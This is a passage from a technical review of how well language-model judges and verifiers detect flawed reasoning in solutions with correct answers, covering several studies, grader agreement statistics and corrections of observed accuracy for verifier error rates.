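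Stronger judges may do better, at least on other kinds of error. In the study of miracle steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged nearly all the solutions that people had marked as flawed. A model had made those errors itself, and many affected the whole argument. The audit therefore does not rule out that some judges can recognise faulty reasoning, but even a stronger judge might still miss one changed digit in 20,000 tokens.

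### Two checks for any score that uses a judge

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judge publish how it responds to inserted errors. The researcher takes several hundred solutions, damages the reasoning while keeping the final answers right, and compares how often the judge approves them before and after. If the approval rate does not change, the score cannot separate sound traces from traces with that kind of damage. The full test of three judges used only about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen3.6 used to judge the solutions in the comparison of older and newer solvers.

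They also recommend reporting the judged score next to plain Pass@k for each solver and benchmark, with more than one token limit and with thinking mode both on and off. Readers can then see how much the judge changed the result, and whether the change persists when the judge and the solver have enough tokens to finish. Reporting the share of right-answer solutions that the judge approved would also help, because the gap between the two scores at large *k* can be zero even when the judge rejects many of these solutions.

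For the first check, a researcher should choose errors like those the solvers actually make. A judge could learn to spot single wrong numbers and still approve an unproved step or a convenient assumption. Graders in the mathematics studies often found these faults in solutions with right answers.

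## Why judges of reasoning follow the final answer

In the tests by Taşaltı and colleagues, two of the three judges missed a wrong number in the middle of a solution but usually detected a wrong answer at the end. One proposed explanation is that a judge solves the problem itself and, if its answer matches the solution's, accepts the steps without checking them closely. Suppose a trace about the pen shop states that 6 × 8 = 46 and then that 48 − 15 = 33. A judge that has already calculated 33 may accept the trace without detecting the error in the first line.

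A judge that follows the final answer would look competent on most collections of solutions, because bad reasoning often leads to a wrong answer. Of the 107 flawed physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 83 had wrong answers, and a judge could catch all of those by comparing answers. To find out whether a judge checks the steps, researchers need solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

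### Right answers with deliberately bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made 1,001 solutions of this kind for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took correct worked solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning in one of four ways, but kept the answer. The examples below are invented.

| Flaw | Pen-shop example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The question no longer says how many pens the shop sells, but the solution still subtracts 15 | 258 |
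| Shuffled steps | 48 − 15 = 33. 6 × 8 = 48. The answer is 33. | 259 |
| Missing step | 6 × 8 = 48. The answer is 33. | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | The only number of pens consistent with the shop's stock is 33, so the answer is 33. | 256 |

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The researchers counted a 3 as a pass and any lower grade as a rejection. As controls, the models also solved 861 of the original problems, graded the original solutions, and graded solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

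Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems, passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. OpenAI's o1 rejected 25.2% of these, GPT-5 rejected 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 79%. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, rejected 83.4% and gave the rest full marks.

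Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the judges might have recognized them by its style. The researchers therefore had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. Five of the judges still rejected between 89% and almost 100% of these.

### How people compare

Sun and colleagues gave the same grading instructions to 195 adults in the United States, all with at least a secondary education. Each person solved 3 school arithmetic problems and graded 9 solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. The same difference was at least 43 points for GPT-5 and at least 11 for Claude Fable 5.

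This difference depends partly on how well the grader solves problems, so it doesn't measure grading alone. It also leaves out sound solutions that a grader wrongly rejects. People rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, 58 percentage points below their rejection rate for the flawed ones. That gap was between 42 and 48 points for GPT-5 and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. By this measure, people distinguished sound from flawed reasoning better than GPT-5 did, but not as well as Claude Fable 5, the best model. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the models' results include harder competition problems.

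### Are shuffled and missing steps errors?

Almost half of the flawed solutions have shuffled or missing steps, and it is debatable whether these are wrong. One shuffled solution, to a problem about Jake watching a 52-hour show, subtracts the 33 hours he has watched by Thursday before working out his hours for each day. Every line is true, and a reader can easily put them in order. In a solution with a missing step, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, one after 20 miles and one 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop and concludes that he rode 25 miles between the stops, without writing that 40 − 15 = 25.

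Neither solution contains an error under the physics grading rules of Yeadon and colleagues, which accept incomplete justifications. Graders as strict as those in the olympiad study by Guo and colleagues could still fail both.

People were close to chance at rejecting solutions with missing steps, which supports the objection for those solutions. The instructions may be partly responsible. They list logical leaps as grounds for a low grade, but only one of their six marked examples leaves out a step, and the reason given for its grade of 0 is that it invents premises. They also define full marks as answering every part of the question "accurately and completely". Henry's solution arguably does this, so a judge that passes it may be applying a reasonable standard.

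The objection is weaker for shuffled steps, because one of the marked examples is a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. GPT-5.4 described the steps in Jake's solution as somewhat scrambled but still gave it a 3, contrary to its instructions. The objection hardly applies to missing premises, where the solution uses a number that isn't given in the question. Two open models that the researchers studied in more detail, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-235B, passed 32% and 27% of those solutions.

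Circular solutions can also be debatable. One is for a problem in which Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution uses invented principles to support its answer of 20 trucks, but it also includes the remark that 20 is the only number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra treated that remark as equivalent to solving *t* + 2*t* = 60 and gave full marks. The researchers count this as making excuses for the solution, though the remark states the right condition.

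Judges are also generous when researchers ask them directly whether an argument is complete. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, deleted steps from the middle of 450 mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, three judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. The reference scores averaged 2.2, but GPT-4.1, one of the three judges, assigned them after seeing the deleted steps. A grader who has not seen those steps could reasonably find the shortened argument complete, so the judges' error may be smaller than the difference between the scores.

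Another approach is to have the model write the bad reasoning itself. In one test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a model produces a right answer with a wrong reason and then evaluates its own output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ten models averaged 0.58, which would be about 79% agreement if chance is one half. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, or roughly chance. Because the test measures whether a model agrees with itself rather than whether it is right, a model that tries to write a wrong reason, accidentally writes a good one and then correctly approves it would score lower.

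### Does the judge solve the problem first?

To see how the judges reached their verdicts, Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 label whether each judge's written reasoning solved the problem first or went through the solution line by line, and whether the judge missed the flaw, noticed something odd but excused it, or penalised it. For some judges, only a summary of the reasoning was available. The researchers report that judges often solved the problem first and many either missed the flaw or excused it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, noticed that Henry's solution never used the 15 miles, assumed that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and gave a 3.

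The labels are only a rough guide. The researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with Haiku on 73% of the labels for how the judge worked, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45. They also told Haiku that the solution was flawed, and defined solving first as a process in which the judge then "glosses over" the student's steps, so the definition already includes part of what the labels are supposed to show.

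By the researchers' own labels, the judge solved the problem first in 38 of the 100 cases and went through the steps in the other 62. The judges also wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving problems, so they were probably doing more than working out an answer and comparing it with the one given.

Solving the problem first is also an unlikely explanation for the failures with missing premises. If the question does not say how many pens the shop sells, a judge cannot solve it from the question alone. To accept the solution, the judge must take the missing number from the solution or recall the original problem.

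Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have similar weaknesses. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 94% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of the flawed ones with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with missing steps. The model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a right answer at the end cannot have raised its scores for earlier steps.

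Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. The model may judge each step too much in isolation, and a step after a gap can look fine when read alone. The training labels may also be wrong. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer, so a bad step can get a good label if the model is strong enough to recover from it. Final answers would then influence the scores through the training data, even though the scoring model never solves the problem.

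### Evidence from inside the models

The researchers also examined the activations of four open models. Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from these activations, in this case whether the reasoning in a solution is valid.

The probe was trained on sound solutions that the judge had passed and flawed solutions that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified 89% of new examples of these two kinds. When the judge had passed a flawed solution, however, the probe classified it as sound more than half the time. As the judge's reasoning continued, the probe's estimate of the probability that such a solution was sound rose from about 50% to more than 80%.

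This probe may have learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning, since the two matched in all its training examples. Such a probe would classify a flawed solution as valid if the judge was about to pass it. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on examples that also included flawed solutions the judge had passed. For GPT-oss-20B, the second probe did little better than chance on those solutions, which suggests that the model does not clearly represent them as invalid.

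The results for each kind of flaw suggest a different conclusion. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions that the judge rejected and the percentage that a probe trained on all three groups identified.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B judge | GPT-oss-20B probe | Qwen3-235B judge | Qwen3-235B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Missing premise | 68 | 66 | 73 | 78 |
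| Shuffled steps | 23 | 84 | 50 | 93 |
| Missing step | 41 | 57 | 38 | 70 |

GPT-oss-20B passed 77% of the shuffled solutions. If the judge and the probe saw the same solutions, the probe must have identified at least 61 of every 77 that the judge passed, which is hard to reconcile with results near chance. Sun and colleagues conclude from the table that the models detect the disorder but disregard it. The probe may instead have learned to recognize shuffled text, even if the model does not treat the order as a fault.

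The researchers used patching to test whether the final answer affects a judge's verdict. They took flawed solutions that the judge had passed and copied them with the final answer increased by 1. They recorded the judge's activations at the wrong answer in each copy, then inserted them while the judge was processing the original solution. The judge therefore read the original steps, but its internal representation of the answer came from the altered copy.

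Patching every layer of the model changed the verdict from pass to fail in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing the answer in the text had a similar effect. The right answer therefore helped many of the flawed solutions pass.

These judges might have missed the bad reasoning even if the answer had not distracted them. Their rejection of the patched solutions doesn't show otherwise, since any judge should reject a wrong answer, even if it missed every other flaw. In one printed example, GPT-oss-20B had passed a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because the first term should have been 21*a*⁵ instead of 22*a*⁵, and the printed excerpt does not mention the circularity. A stronger test would count how often the judge names the original flaw after patching. The researchers say the answer is only one cause, since the failure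 rate varies greatly with the kind of flaw.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

The judges in these tests had to work out the answer themselves. Yeadon and colleagues studied the effect of giving judges the reference answer. Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step in the 237 physics traces. In the known-correct condition, the prompt included a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.

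The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed traces the judge flags and the share of clean traces it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the share of flawed traces in which the judge named exactly the right step.

| Reference answer | Balanced accuracy | First false step named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Presented as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
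| Presented as known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Revealed as correct after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

Judges seem to do much better when given a trusted reference answer, but a program could beat their average in every condition without reading any of the reasoning. If it flagged each trace whose answer differed from the reference, it would flag 83 of the 107 flawed traces and none of the 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

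Part of the judges' gain came from fewer false alarms, since the share of clean traces they passed rose from 0.655 to 0.757. The improvement in detecting errors came from traces with wrong answers, where recall (the share that judges flagged) rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer and an error, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030) and fell for six of the eight judges. The study therefore found no evidence that the reference helps judges catch these errors, but the sample is too small to establish that it hurts.

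Among traces with right answers, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.597. The judges became more willing to pass a trace whose answer matched the reference, so they wrongly flagged fewer sound traces but also caught fewer flawed ones.

The reference also hid large differences between judges. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, close to chance, and Claude Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, they flagged 96% and 99% of the traces with wrong answers, respectively. Someone who tested them only on those traces would conclude that they were about equally good at checking physics.

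Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, found even less benefit from giving judges the correct answer. Four models checked solutions from PRMBench, a benchmark for finding faulty steps, with and without the answer. They checked 200 items for each of three kinds of error. The answer made no statistically significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and error type, and the improvement in the other was very small. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but knowing the answer clearly did not make these models much better checkers.

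### Swapping the reference answer

Traces with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also tested seven of the judges by changing the reference answer while keeping the trace the same. In the first test, they took 82 flawed traces with wrong answers and presented each trace's own answer as the correct one. If a trace about the pen shop concluded that 31 pens were left, for example, the judge would be told that 31 was correct.

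The false reference lowered the share of traces that judges flagged by 65.9 percentage points compared with the true reference, and by 39 points compared with no reference. It therefore did more than remove the help that a true reference gives.

A false reference that matched the trace's final answer also made judges drop errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference had correctly identified the step with the error. The same judge passed the trace in 2 of those cases when shown the true reference, and in 98 when shown the false one.

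The second test used 50 traces with no errors according to the reference labels. The judges were given a wrong answer as the correct one, taken from another model's attempt at the same question. The share of traces they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step before the conclusion. The output format called for a step number, so some judges may have been guessing where an error had to be.

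Even strong judges were affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the flawed traces without a reference answer, but 27% when given a false one that matched the trace's answer. Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 83% to 19%. The effect was smallest for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which flagged almost every trace anyway.

This can also happen by accident when a benchmark's reference answer is wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer, the match may lead a judge that receives the reference to approve the faulty reasoning behind the answer.

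### When it is reasonable to trust the answer

A judge given the right answer should use it as evidence. In the physics data, 45% of all traces are flawed, compared with 16% of those with right answers and all of those with wrong ones. When a trace's answer is right, the judge should therefore rate its reasoning as less likely to be flawed. Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on a trustworthy reference is not necessarily irrational.

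A judge can even have good reason to dismiss an apparent error. If the error would have changed the answer, and the answer is known to be right, the judge has probably misread the step. In the swap test, the judges were given false information, so sensible reasoning could lead them to the wrong verdict. But a right answer is no reason to dismiss an error that would not have affected it, and most of the errors in the 24 right-answer traces would not have affected the answer.

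Even with this defence, judges remain hard to measure. When a judge is given a reference answer, its score reflects both how well it checks arguments and how well it compares two answers. The score also depends on how many of the flawed traces have wrong answers. It may therefore be a poor guide to the judge's performance in a corruption experiment, where the traces of most interest contain an inserted error but still reach the correct answer. Comparing answers cannot expose the error in any of those traces, and a matching reference may make the judge more likely to pass them.

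Withholding the reference does not fully remove the answer's influence, because a judge can often work the answer out. To hide the trace's conclusion as well, Yeadon and colleagues showed the judges one step at a time, without the later steps or the reference. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and the judges named the right step in 20% of flawed traces instead of 26%. This does not show that hiding the conclusion alone would be harmful, because the set-up also changed the task. The judge made a separate decision at every step, so a long trace gave it many chances to raise a false alarm, and it could not use later steps to interpret earlier ones.

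### Detecting an error and locating it

A judge can correctly report that a trace contains an error but point to the wrong step. Mittal and Arike measured detecting an error and locating it separately. In each of their 450 solutions, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it no longer followed from the step before, for example by adding a term that the original had subtracted. The other steps stayed the same, including any final answer. The judge had to name the first bad step or report that there was none.

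| Judge | Flagged altered solutions | Flagged unaltered solutions | Named the altered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges' high detection rates are less impressive given how often they also flagged solutions that people had approved step by step. GPT-4.1 flagged more than half of these approved solutions, so it probably flagged some of the altered ones without detecting the actual error. When the judges flagged an altered solution, they named the wrong step in 28% to 37% of cases.

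The judges raised false alarms less often when they assessed only one step, with the earlier steps as context. They detected 83% to 95% of the altered steps and wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of the originals. Checking a whole solution gives a judge many more chances to object.

These results also suggest that the final answer does not fully explain judges' failures. The judges flagged altered solutions 34 to 54 points more often than unaltered ones, even though the text after the altered step had not changed. In the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues, changing one number had no measurable effect on approval. But that audit used different instructions and much longer solutions than C2-Faith, where solutions typically had 13 steps and the altered steps were deliberately illogical. Judges can therefore notice an error in a solution with a right answer, at least when the solution is short and the error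 is clear.

A judge's strictness can also change greatly between tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Flash approved 93% of the unaltered mathematics solutions in the audit. In the physics study, without a reference answer, it flagged 94.5% of all traces. These included 97% of the flawed traces, the highest rate of any judge, but it passed only 8% of the clean ones. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate from the same task.

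A reference answer helps judges detect errors more than it helps them locate errors. In the physics study, judges missed 38% of flawed traces without the trusted reference and 17% with it. The share of flawed traces in which they named the right step rose by 12 points, but the share in which they named a later step rose by 14 points, from 21% to 35%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the judges may have worked backwards from the conclusion, though the study did not test this.

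Some of these mistakes reflect doubt about the correct location, since people in the pilot study often disagreed about which step was the first false one. In 19 traces, the human annotators and the debating models all chose the step marked in the final labels. Judges with the trusted reference located the error in 63% of those traces, compared with 38% of all flawed traces. The 19 probably contained clearer errors than most, so 63% is likely too high an estimate for the rest.

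When researchers insert an error into a sound reasoning trace, they know which step is the first false one. They can therefore count the error as detected only if the judge names that step and explains what is wrong with it, and not if the judge expresses a vague suspicion or objects to a different step.

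## Checking a verifier against human and reference grading

A verifier's published error rates may not hold for a new experiment, as xVerify-3B-Ia's uneven results in mathematics showed. Altering the traces may also change the error rates. Researchers can measure the rates for their own experiment by having people grade a sample of its outputs and comparing those grades with the verifier's.

### Grading rules and samples

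The graders need to know whether they are grading the answer or the reasoning, and by what rules. Rules for answers have to cover units, rounding and equivalent forms, while rules for reasoning have to cover missing justifications, harmless slips and errors that the model later corrects.

A small pilot can show where the annotation rules are unclear. In the pilot for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators disagreed most about approaches that a model tries and then abandons, so the researchers settled on a rule for these before the main study. They also removed two questions from the form. One asked how coherent the trace was, and annotators had given the same rating in 92% of cases. The other asked for the type of error, and two categories had accounted for about three quarters of the labels.

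The sample should include outputs from the unaltered run, each kind of alteration and each cut position. If people grade only unaltered outputs, they cannot tell whether the verifier rejects more right answers after an alteration.

A simple random sample may contain very few of the verifier's mistakes, so it helps to grade a larger share of the rare or disputed cases and then reweight the results. Suppose a verifier accepts 1,800 of the 2,000 answers in one condition and rejects 200. People grade 100 randomly chosen answers from each group and find that 2 of the accepted answers are wrong and 30 of the rejected ones are right. Each graded answer represents 18 answers in the accepted group and 2 in the rejected group. The verifier has therefore accepted about 1,764 right answers and 36 wrong ones, and rejected about 60 right answers and 140 wrong ones.

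The verifier's sensitivity is 97% (1,764/1,824) and its specificity is 80% (140/176). Without the weights, the same grades would give a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 97%, and the verifier would seem too strict when it is too lenient.

### What graders should not see

The experimenter should hide the verifier's verdict and the trace's experimental condition from graders. Graders who know the verdict may look for reasons to agree with it, and graders who know that a trace is from an altered condition may look harder for errors.

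*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that a conclusion can influence how people read the reasoning for it. In the study, 800 people each read one model-written explanation of a moral judgement about a scenario with an image. The researchers had inserted an error into many of the explanations. Readers who agreed more with the model's judgement were less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). The correlation is weak, and the influence may partly run the other way, because someone who notices an error has a reason to reject the judgement. The readers were also crowdworkers considering moral questions, not experts checking mathematics.

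Deciding whether graders should see the reference answer is harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error in each of several thousand solutions. Experts who were unsure how to solve a problem hesitated over their labels, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions. This makes hard problems easier to grade, but it may also make graders less critical of a solution whose final answer is correct. As a compromise, graders can record one judgement before they see the reference and another afterwards, so that the experimenter can count how many labels change.

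### How closely graders agree

At least two people should grade each output independently, and someone who doesn't know who gave which label should settle their disagreements. The physics study shows how much the labels' reliability depends on the question. Its pilot compared labels from pairs of people, and its main study compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two language models.

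| Judgement | Agreement between people in the pilot | Agreement between physicists and models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Which step is the first false one | 0.434 | 0.514 |

Counting neighbouring steps as a match raises agreement in the pilot from 0.434 to 0.643. Many of the disagreements about location were therefore small, though a looser rule also makes chance matches more likely. In the main study, agreement was 0.514, counting only traces in which both sides named a step. Choosing steps at random would have produced agreement of about 0.15.

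Human disagreement also limits how well a judge can appear to do. Suppose that each grader is wrong at the same rate *e*, whether or not the trace contains an error, and that graders make their mistakes independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two graders make errors independently and at the same rate, an agreement of 0.859 implies that each is wrong about 8% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match a single grader on only about 92% of traces. A majority vote of three such graders would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The real error rate is probably higher, because graders tend to miss the same subtle errors.

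The main physics study had less human grading than recommended in this procedure. Physicists annotated only 174 of the 237 traces, and nearly all of those had a single annotator. The debating models labelled every trace, and the lead researcher set the label himself for 42 of them. The researchers did not test the two debating models as judges because those models had helped produce the labels.

### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

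A high rate of agreement between people and a verifier can hide a serious weakness. Suppose people grade 100 answers and compare their grades with the verifier's verdicts:

| | People mark right | People mark wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Verifier rejects | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 94 answers, but a verifier that accepted everything would agree with people on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

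κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the verifier and the human graders graded independently, each at their usual rates. The chance that both mark an answer right is 0.90 × 0.92, and the chance that both mark it wrong is 0.10 × 0.08. Their sum, p_e, is 0.836, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. For the verifier that accepts everything, kappa is 0.

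Kappa does not distinguish between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. This verifier accepts 88 of the 90 right answers, a sensitivity of 98%, but rejects only 6 of the 10 wrong ones, a specificity of 60%. Kappa also depends on the proportion of answers that are right. If the verifier kept the same two error rates but 99% of the answers were right, kappa would be about 0.31. An experimenter should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, with kappa at most as a supplement.

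Both rates need confidence intervals. A specificity of 60% has a 95% interval of about 31% to 83% when measured on ten wrong answers, and about 50% to 69% when measured on 100.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify to Amplify* that when a verifier checks each step as a model writes, a false accept is often more harmful than a false reject, because the model may build on the wrong step, whereas it can try again after a false reject. In a corruption experiment, a false reject counts as a failure to recover and a false accept counts as a recovery, so both distort the result.

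### Intervals clustered by question

Most interval formulas assume that the graded outputs are independent, but outputs that answer the same question usually aren't. If a verifier cannot read the reference answer to one question, it may misjudge every right answer to that question. Yeadon and colleagues had three traces for each of 79 questions. If all three traces for a question always had the same result, the 237 traces would contain only as much information as 79 independent ones, and the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as the standard one.

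To account for this, the researchers used a cluster bootstrap. They drew 79 questions at random with replacement, kept all the traces for each question drawn, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Clustering matters even more in large corruption experiments. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, the 168,000 mathematics continuations per model came from 600 problems, or 280 per problem.

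### Mistakes that two verifiers share

To save time, an experimenter might run two verifiers and ask people to grade only the answers on which they disagree. This shows which verifier is right more often in a dispute, but it misses every mistake that the two have in common. Let *d* be the share of answers on which they disagree, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so

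average error rate = d/2 + b

Two verifiers that agree on 95% of answers could each have an error rate of 2.5%, or 12.5% if they also share mistakes on another 10% of answers. Grading only the disagreements leaves *b*, the share of answers both get wrong, unknown.

When o3 and Math-Verify disagreed in the cases Aggarwal and colleagues collected, o3 was right 94% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary answers could be higher if the two are nearly always right when they agree, or lower if they often make the same mistake.

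For the same reason, agreement between two models does not validate either one. They may have learned from similar data, mishandle the same notation, or both accept a trace because its final answer looks right. An experimenter can estimate *b* by also grading a random sample of the answers on which the verifiers agree. If people grade 300 of them and find no mistakes, the true rate of shared mistakes among those answers is probably below 1%.

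### Published sets with labelled steps

Checking a judge of reasoning requires reference labels for steps as well as answers, and few large datasets have them. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models, with the first error marked in each flawed solution. Three experts graded each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed, so the table covers only the solutions they kept.

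| Source of the problems | Solutions | First three experts agreed, flawed solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 67% | 96% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 59% | 92% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 53% | 85% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 48% | 80% | 51.8% |

Experts agreed less on harder problems. They also agreed less on flawed solutions than on sound ones, partly because agreeing on a flawed solution required naming the same step. These percentages exclude the discarded solutions, so the experts' agreement on the full set must have been lower. The researchers probably discarded more flawed solutions than sound ones, in which case the last column understates how often right answers came with flawed reasoning.

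The discards probably also make ProcessBench easier than an unfiltered sample, because the clearest cases remain. Zheng and colleagues removed the fewer than 1% of solutions whose final answers were wrong according to the reference but in which the experts found no error. Some of these may have had wrong reference answers, so researchers cannot use the benchmark to test how a judge handles wrong reference answers of this kind.

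Its main score, called F1, differs from the usual measure of that name. It is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where the judge must name the exact step that is wrong, and its accuracy on sound solutions, where it must find no error. A judge that scores 40% on flawed solutions and 90% on sound ones has an F1 of 55%. The score penalises a judge that is good at only one task, but it doesn't show whether low accuracy on flawed solutions comes from missing errors or from naming the wrong step.

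Other sets are smaller or narrower. In PRM800K, a set of human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions suitable for this task, because many of the other test solutions stop at the first error. MathCheck-GSM has 516 test cases with synthetic errors in school arithmetic. The physics set has 237 traces from much newer models.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used ProcessBench to compare models trained to score individual steps. A model trained on automatically produced labels had a very low F1, which the paper presents as a sign that such labels are a poor substitute for human ones.

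A published set is useful for comparing judges, but it does not replace grading the experiment's own traces. The solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, and another model redrew the step breaks to make them more uniform. A judge that does well on these solutions may do much worse on a 20,000-token trace that contains abandoned attempts and corrections.

### What injected errors and formal proofs add

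Injecting errors produces more labelled traces with little effort. In the CoT-Pass@k audit, this kind of test showed that some judges missed changed numbers. Someone still has to check the edits, since an inserted step may be true. In Park and colleagues' study, annotators confirmed the intended type of error in 95.8% of the edited explanations and found an additional, unintended error in 3.3%.

The result also depends on which errors the experimenter chooses. Park and colleagues' readers reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step or premise. They also reported an error in 16% of clean explanations. In a separate analysis of unedited explanations, omissions were the most common error. If an experimenter inserted equal numbers of the three kinds, these readers would detect 58% of the errors.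 If the experimenter inserted eight omissions for every one contradiction and one invented detail, they would detect about 45%.

Injecting errors into traces tests whether a judge can detect the chosen kinds of error, but doesn't measure how often it misses the errors models make on their own. It also can't measure false rejects unless people have confirmed that the unedited traces are sound.

Formal proof checking avoids disagreements between graders. It uses a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and rules, though there is a small risk of a fault in the program. But most traces are written in ordinary language, so a person or model has to translate them first. The translator might misstate the problem or fill in a gap in the original, so a formal proof of the right answer doesn't show that the trace was sound.

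Many questions also have no complete formal version. Balcan and colleagues write that formal methods do not directly extend to the varied areas where people use language models. In the violin question from the physics data, for instance, a program could check the algebra for a resonance frequency, but a person would still have to judge whether the equations describe a violin with a mute on its bridge.

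### Correcting an observed accuracy

Once an experimenter knows a verifier's error rates, they can correct the accuracy that it reports. Let *p* be the true share of right answers, *s* the verifier's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The verifier accepts a share *s* of the right answers and a share 1 − *c* of the wrong ones, so the observed accuracy is

p' = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms with *p* gives p' = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c), and solving for *p* gives

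p = (p' + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' outputs. The denominator, s + c − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

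Suppose *s* is 0.95, *c* is 0.90, and corrupting the traces lowers true accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70. The verifier's sensitivity could stay the same after the corruption, or it could fall to 0.85 if, for example, the corruption makes models format their answers unusually.

| Condition | Sensitivity | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before corruption | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.865 |
| After corruption, same verifier errors | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.695 |
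| After corruption, more false rejects | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.625 |

The true fall in accuracy is 0.20. If the verifier's error rates stay the same, the measured fall is 0.17, because an imperfect verifier multiplies every difference by J, here 0.85. If sensitivity drops, the measured fall is 0.24. Correcting with the original error rates then moves the result further from the true value, lowering the accuracy estimate from 0.625 to 0.618 and increasing the fall to 0.28. Correcting with the error rates from the corrupted condition recovers the true accuracy of 0.70.

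A change in sensitivity can even create an apparent effect where none exists. If true accuracy stayed at 0.90 and only sensitivity dropped, to 0.85, observed accuracy would fall by 9 percentage points, from 0.865 to 0.775.

### When error rates differ between groups

The same problem has produced badly wrong results in comparisons between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions in the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. Raw verdicts from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

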